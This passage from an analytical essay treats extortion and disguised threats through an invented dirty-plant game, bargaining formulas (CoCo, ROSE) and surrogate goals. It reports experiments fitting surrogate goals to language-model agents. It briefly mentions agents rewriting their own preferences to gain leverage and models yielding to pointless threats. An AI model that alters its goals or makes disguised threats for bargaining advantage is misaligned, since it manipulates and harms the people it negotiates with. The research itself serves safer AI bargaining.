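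When the winning strategy met its own copy, the text was consistent with both sharing or both keeping the money. The model selected sharing. An interpreter with a similar leaning towards fairness might choose the peaceful outcome when a target and a threatener submit strategies that depend on each other. But the threatener could avoid this by submitting a strategy that leaves nothing to interpret, such as always building dirty.

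The strategy that came second punished players who exploited others and players who were too generous to exploiters. It shared with only three of the nine strategies, including itself. Targets could adopt a similar rule and refuse to help any target that pays a threatener, since each payment gives other threateners a reason to build. But the recipients in Glass's game could not retaliate, whereas a threatener would try to break up such a group by targeting the member with the most to lose.

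## Rules that do not depend on motive

A target that can't find out why an owner built a dirty plant can still adopt a rule that treats every owner alike. The simplest such rules are paying everyone and paying no one. In the running example, whose figures are all invented, a target facing 10 genuine owners and 90 potential threateners loses 2,100 by paying everyone and 500 by paying no one. It can do much better by changing what an owner gains from building a dirty plant.

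### Paying only for the filter

Suppose the target announces that it will pay 1.1 for any filter and never more. A filter costs 1, so an owner who accepts gains 0.1. A threatener would get 9 + 1.1 − 1 = 9.1 from a dirty plant and 10 from a clean one, so it builds clean. A genuine owner accepts because it ends up with 12.1 instead of 12. The target pays 10 × 1.1 = 11 in all, compared with 239 when it relies on a good test of motive.

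This payment cap works even if the target mistakes every threatener for a genuine owner, because a profit of 0.1 is less than the disguise's cost of 1. For the same reason, the target could pay up to 2 for a filter. The target needs to know what filters cost and roughly what a threatener gives up by building dirty, but not what any particular owner wants. A cap close to the cost of incineration would have removed most of the profit from making extra HFC-23.

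Genuine owners lose the profit of 20 they would have made at a price of 21, but they are still slightly better off than if the target had ignored them. The rule is harder on owners whose costs are higher than the target believes. Suppose fitting a filter also interrupts production for two of the ten, raising the total cost to 5 for each. They turn down the 1.1, and the target loses 8 × 1.1 + 2 × 50 = 108.8.

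If the target offers 5 to anyone who reports a cost of 5, every owner will report that cost. A threatener would get 9 + 5 − 1 = 13 from a dirty plant, so all 100 owners would build one, and the target would lose 500, as much as if it refused everybody. The target can avoid some of this by taking bids from filter makers and paying the winner directly, but it would still have to take the owner's word about lost production. Paying cost plus 10% is also risky, because owners then earn more by choosing expensive filters. On a filter that costs 20, the extra 10% is 2, twice the cost of the disguise.

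The cap also fails against owners who value clean and dirty plants equally, because even a profit of 0.1 will make them build dirty plants. But even if all 90 threateners were like this, the target would pay only 110 for 100 filters, far less than the 500 it would lose by refusing everyone.

The cap has a more basic problem when stopping the harm means giving up something that only the owner can value. Suppose no filter exists, and an owner can stop the harm only by converting its dirty plant into a clean one. Suppose also that the conversion itself is free. A genuine owner gives up 2 by converting, so the target offers 2.1. A threatener prefers a clean plant anyway, so it builds a dirty one, converts it and ends up with 12.1. If all 90 threateners do this, the target pays 210. To pay less, it would have to find out which owners really value a dirty plant at 12, and it adopted the cap to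 avoid having to do that.

The target also has to refuse to pay more than its cap. An owner can reject 1.1 and hold out for 21, which the target would still rather pay than lose 50. If the low offer stays open, a threatener risks little by holding out, and it will build a dirty plant if it thinks its chance of getting 21 is above about 4.5%. The cap therefore requires as firm a commitment as refusing everyone does. But it should be easier to keep, because as long as the genuine owners accept the offer, the target avoids the ten unfiltered plants that would give it a reason to back down if it refused everyone.

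### Charging for the harm, whoever causes it

A government could make the owners pay instead. If an owner owes 50 for running a dirty plant without a filter, a genuine owner fits a filter and gets 12 − 1 = 11, still more than it would get from a clean plant. A threatener would get only 8 from a dirty plant with a filter, so it builds a clean one. As with the payment cap, there are ten filtered dirty plants and ninety clean ones, but here the genuine owners pay for the filters, which cost 10 in total, and the target loses nothing.

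The economist Ronald Coase noticed this kind of symmetry. Under the Coase theorem, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient arrangement whoever holds the rights. The target pays for a filter if the owner has a right to pollute, and the owner pays for it otherwise.

Extortion was an early objection to Coase's result. In a history of the debate, Medema (2016) traces it to Stanislaw Wellisz, who suggested in 1964 that people could threaten to create harmful businesses to collect bribes. There was little early criticism of the result, and most of it concerned such long-run effects. Much more criticism followed in the 1970s.

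The simplest version of the theorem takes the polluter and the victim as given. But if owners can sell the right to pollute for 21, more people will build dirty plants: 100 instead of 10 in the example. A defender could reply that if bargaining were really free, the threatener would never build the worse plant, because the target would pay it in advance to build a clean one. The claim about efficiency would then hold, but the target would still be poorer, and people would have a reason to spend money on making their threats believable. A charge removes the reward without anyone having to ask why an owner chose a dirty plant.

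Whether an act is lawful also helps determine whether a demand based on it is lawful. Berman (2010) observes in *Blackmail* that it is ordinarily permissible to threaten a permissible act, but not an impermissible one. Because draining the water was lawful, Edward Pickles could lawfully ask the city to pay him to stop. If the law had forbidden the drainage, the same request would have been extortion. But a person who may lawfully reveal a secret may still commit a crime by demanding money to keep it.

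A law that banned the demand itself, and identified it by the strategic structure of the situation, would cover far too much. *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* points out that if this structure defines blackmail, blackmail is everywhere in ordinary social life. A law that regulates the harm instead does not have to distinguish a blackmailer from a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays.

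The cost to innocent owners depends on whether the law charges for the harm or bans it. Suppose an owner cannot fit a filter and values a dirty plant at 70. If it must pay 50 for the harm, it still builds the dirty plant and keeps 20. Under a ban, it builds a clean plant and gets 10. A charge equal to the harm stops only projects whose gain is too small to justify the harm, while a ban also stops some whose gain would justify it.

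Someone has to measure the harm, and the target knows best how much it minds. If the target receives the money paid for the harm, it has a reason to exaggerate, to move next door to a plant, or even to cultivate a dislike of smoke. The owner then has to apply the no-payment test to the target's complaint. Paying the money into a public fund removes the profit, but a target might still exaggerate to close a factory it dislikes for other reasons.

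Lawmakers must also decide whose dislikes count. Smoke is an easy case because it harms almost everyone. If the law covers only common harms, a threatener can choose an unusual one, as Alice did when she threatened to mistreat animals that only Bob cared about. But a law that counted every dislike would let anyone obstruct any activity by objecting to it. Forethought's essay warns of a related danger, that a majority might ban activities it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly.

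Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the law can draw an objective line around threats. They also say it isn't obvious that a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone. A charge avoids having to draw that line, but the parties would still have to agree on what counts as harm. People with very different values may not agree, and those who expect to profit from threats have no reason to help. A charge is also useless against an owner beyond the reach of any shared law, as a foreign state or another civilization might be.

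### Bargaining without a reward for destruction

Parties without a common authority could still agree on a formula for sharing the gains from cooperation, but some formulas give a larger share to a party with more power to destroy. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, explains how this happens with the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value.

Under this formula, the parties choose the plan with the greatest total payoff. Each also chooses a fallback to carry out if the talks fail, and they split equally the plan's improvement over the result of the two fallbacks. A party therefore does best by choosing the fallback that maximises its own payoff minus the other's. If it could do something that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for not doing it. Every party therefore has a reason to look for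 more harmful threats, even though it need never carry them out.

With the plant, the threatener's best fallback is to build dirty, which gives it 9 and the target −50, a total of −41. A clean plant gives a total of 10, an improvement of 51. Each party gets half of that improvement, so the threatener ends up with 34.5 and the target with −24.5.

Diffractor suggests allowing only fallbacks that each side would choose for its own benefit if talks failed. A threatener would fall back on a clean plant, so it would earn 10 and the target would pay it nothing. A genuine owner would fall back on a dirty plant, which gives the two sides a total of −38. A filtered plant raises that total to 11, so each side gains 24.5. The target pays the owner 25.5, which leaves the owner with 36.5. A threatener that passes as a genuine owner collects the same payment and ends up with 9 − 1 + 25.5 = 33.5.

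So under this formula, an agent gains nothing from open leverage but a great deal from disguising it. A commenter on the post makes the related objection that such a fallback gives agents an extra reason to change their preferences before they bargain. An agent that rewrote itself to want dirty plants would be doing this.

A later proposal, the ROSE value, removes most of the reward for both. The name stands for random-order surplus extraction. Imagine that a coin toss decides which party commits first. That party chooses a move and claims as much as it can while still leaving the other no worse off than if the other simply chose its own best reply. For any move, this amount is

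greatest total possible after the move − most the other could get for itself after the move.

The second party receives what remains of the largest total the two could reach together. Each party's ROSE value is the average of what it receives in the two orders.

Now suppose the first party acquires a button that destroys 1,000 of the other party's wealth, whatever the other party does. If the first party presses it, both terms in the formula fall by 1,000, so their difference doesn't change and the button is worthless in the negotiation.

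In the plant example, the target can only decide what to pay, and both orders lead to the same result. The owner ends up with the value it places on its favourite plant, which is 10 for a threatener and 12 for a genuine owner. A genuine owner values its filtered plant at 11, so the target pays 1 to make up the difference. This is the same as the payment cap without the extra 0.1.

| Formula | Threatener with known motive | Genuine owner | Threatener that passes as genuine |
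|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | 34.5 | 36.5 | 33.5 |
| Equal split from a sincere fallback | 10 | 36.5 | 33.5 |
| ROSE value | 10 | 12 | 9 |

Under the CoCo value, a threatener has no reason to disguise a threat, because an open threat gives it a slightly higher payoff. Under the ROSE value, a disguise lowers its payoff by 1.

The ROSE value still rewards some threats, because it fully neutralises only harm that the other party can't avoid by giving in. Suppose the threatener builds a plant with a coin meter that lets it run clean only if the target has put in 50. If the threatener commits first, the target loses 50 whether it pays or suffers the smoke, so the threatener gets 60. If the target commits first to paying nothing, the threatener runs the plant clean and gets 10. On average, the threatener gets 35 and the target gets −25, about the same as under the CoCo value. When the threatener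 wants something other than money, such as the use of a field, its reward can't exceed what it could get from the field, however severe the harm.

The formula can also underpay honest sellers. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. He gains nothing by throwing it away, so under the ROSE value Alice owes him about one cent. If the ingredients cost $1, he has lost about 99 cents.

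Bob can avoid this loss by agreeing on a price before he bakes. At that point he can still keep his dollar, so Alice has to promise him $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want the loaf, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she does. He covers his costs, but Alice still gets nearly all the benefit of the trade.

A vending machine would give Bob a better deal. If the loaf is worth $4 to Alice and the machine won't release it for less, Bob gets $4 when he commits first and almost nothing when she does, for an average of about $2. But the vending machine works like the threatener's coin meter, since each withholds something until the other party pays. To allow one and forbid the other, the parties have to agree on a default point, such as one where Alice has no bread and the target has clean air.

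A rule can also go too far in ignoring the power to destroy. One attempt to extend the ROSE value to larger groups failed on an example in which a bomb will level a shared house unless someone puts a dollar in it. If we treat the bomb as a party that slightly prefers to explode, it resembles a genuine owner, and the residents should obviously pay. The formula gave the bomb too little, so it would have exploded. The final version of the formula gives every party at least what it could secure on its own.

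### Giving threateners a harmless target

A surrogate goal can make threats much less destructive, though it doesn't stop them from being profitable. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, a woman who might face death threats makes herself care even more about preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across than about staying alive. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives.

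*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, however the bargaining turns out. The threatener keeps the same chance of getting what it wants, so it has less reason to resist the change than to resist a policy of refusal. The target also doesn't need to work out how strong its bargaining position is, as it would if it offered a fixed sum to be left alone.

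The threatener must find the surrogate goal at least as good to threaten as the original. Threatening it should take about as many resources, and the threatener must believe the target really cares about it. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends announcing the surrogate goal before adopting it, because afterwards the target has a reason to keep its new weakness secret.

The number of people who share a goal also matters. A woman's relatives want her to live but don't care about platinum spheres, so a death threat puts pressure on more people than a threat involving the spheres. Similarly, smoke might upset a whole town, while only the target cares about the surrogate.

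Uncertainty can also make a surrogate goal less attractive to a threatener. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener that chooses between goals by how vulnerable each seems. In one version, a threat is worth 1 − 1/x to the threatener, where x is the vulnerability of the goal. The threatener loses heavily if the target turns out to care very little, and gains only slightly if the target cares more than expected.

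If estimates of vulnerability follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, the threatener chooses the surrogate only when

μ<sub>s</sub> − σ<sub>s</sub>²/2 > μ<sub>i</sub> − σ<sub>i</sub>²/2.

Here μ is the average logarithm of vulnerability and σ measures the uncertainty, with s for the surrogate and i for the initial goal. If the threatener knows exactly how vulnerable the initial goal is, but σ is 1 for the surrogate, the formula implies that the threatener will switch only if the surrogate seems about 2.7 times as vulnerable on average. To achieve that, the target may have to give in more readily, which weakens its bargaining position. Baumann says it isn't clear that real situations involve such severe trade-offs, and a threatener that likes to gamble might even prefer the uncertain goal.

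### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as it would have spent spreading the rumours. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

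The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt explaining the surrogate goal. The second was fine-tuning, in which the model learned from examples to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones. The third had three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and finally responded to the translation without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. The fourth added fine-tuning for the translation step.

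The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all old models by now, and only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned. The ordinary prompt needed adjusting even before a surrogate goal was added. Some models tended never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones, so anyone could exploit an agent like that without a disguise.

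Fine-tuning made the responses to the two kinds of threat most similar, and the three-step method did nearly as well. The simple prompt did much worse on every model. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal shouldn't affect an agent's behaviour when nobody is making a threat. To check this, Oesterheld and colleagues tested models on 1,216 other scenarios in which they could prevent money from burning, for instance in a fire or an art installation. The models' probability of acting changed by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points at most with the three-step method, slightly over 5 with the simple prompt, and about 9 with fine-tuning. When a model answered the simple prompt without first writing out its reasoning, the probability changed by more than 10 points. The simple prompt also made Claude 3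 Opus perform much worse on some tests of general ability, apparently because it refused more questions, while the three-step method had little or no effect.

These results are encouraging for open threats, but the experiments didn't test whether a model could recognise a threat disguised as an ordinary project, because the threateners in the scenarios said plainly what they would do and what they wanted. With the three-step method, a model that missed the threat in the first step wouldn't translate it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay suggests activating a surrogate goal only when someone makes a threat, but acknowledges that telling threats from mutually beneficial trade is quite difficult.

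Real targets can also do more than pay or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a business that answers a negative advertising campaign with a positive one. No response to burnt money clearly corresponds to running a positive campaign, so it is hard to say how an agent with the surrogate goal should respond.

### Would a disguised threatener switch?

The plant example suggests that a meaningless surrogate should separate threateners from genuine owners very well, though this is an argument, not an experimental finding. A genuine owner makes smoke because a dirty plant is useful to it, but it has no reason to burn money or make platinum spheres. Anyone who does either in front of the target is almost certainly hoping for a concession.

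That is also why a threatener that relies on disguise would avoid the surrogate. The target can see that a threat to burn money is leverage and will refuse under the disregard rule, but a dirty plant may still pass as genuine. A threat to burn money also has the credibility problem that Ellsberg described, which a running plant avoids.

To draw threateners away from dirty plants, the target would have to give in to surrogate threats often enough to make them at least as profitable. Suppose it uses a test with a false pass rate of 10%, so that all 90 threateners build dirty plants and it loses 4,478. It now adopts a surrogate goal and gives in to 10% of threats to burn 1, paying 20 each time. A threatener that builds a clean plant and commits itself to this threat gets 30 if the target pays and 9 if it refuses, or 11.1 on average, which is slightly more than the 11 it could expect from a disguised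 plant.

If all 90 switch, the target pays nine of them a total of 180, and the other 81 burn their money without hurting anyone. The target still loses 239 to the genuine owners, for a total of 419. This is a large improvement for a target that can't make its test any stricter. But if it could commit to paying only half of the owners who pass the test, it would lose 369.5, and with a payment cap it would lose only 11.

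A known 10% chance of payment would also attract people who could never have passed as owners of a useful plant, since anyone with money can threaten to burn it. Each newcomer would cost the target 2 on average, so if 41 came, the target would have done better to refuse everyone from the start.

A surrogate goal is therefore more useful against open threats that the target can't deter than against disguised leverage. The target can still combine it with a payment cap or a policy of refusal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests adopting the surrogate goal first. Threateners may try to punish a target for policies that reduce their profits, and the punishment could then fall on the surrogate.
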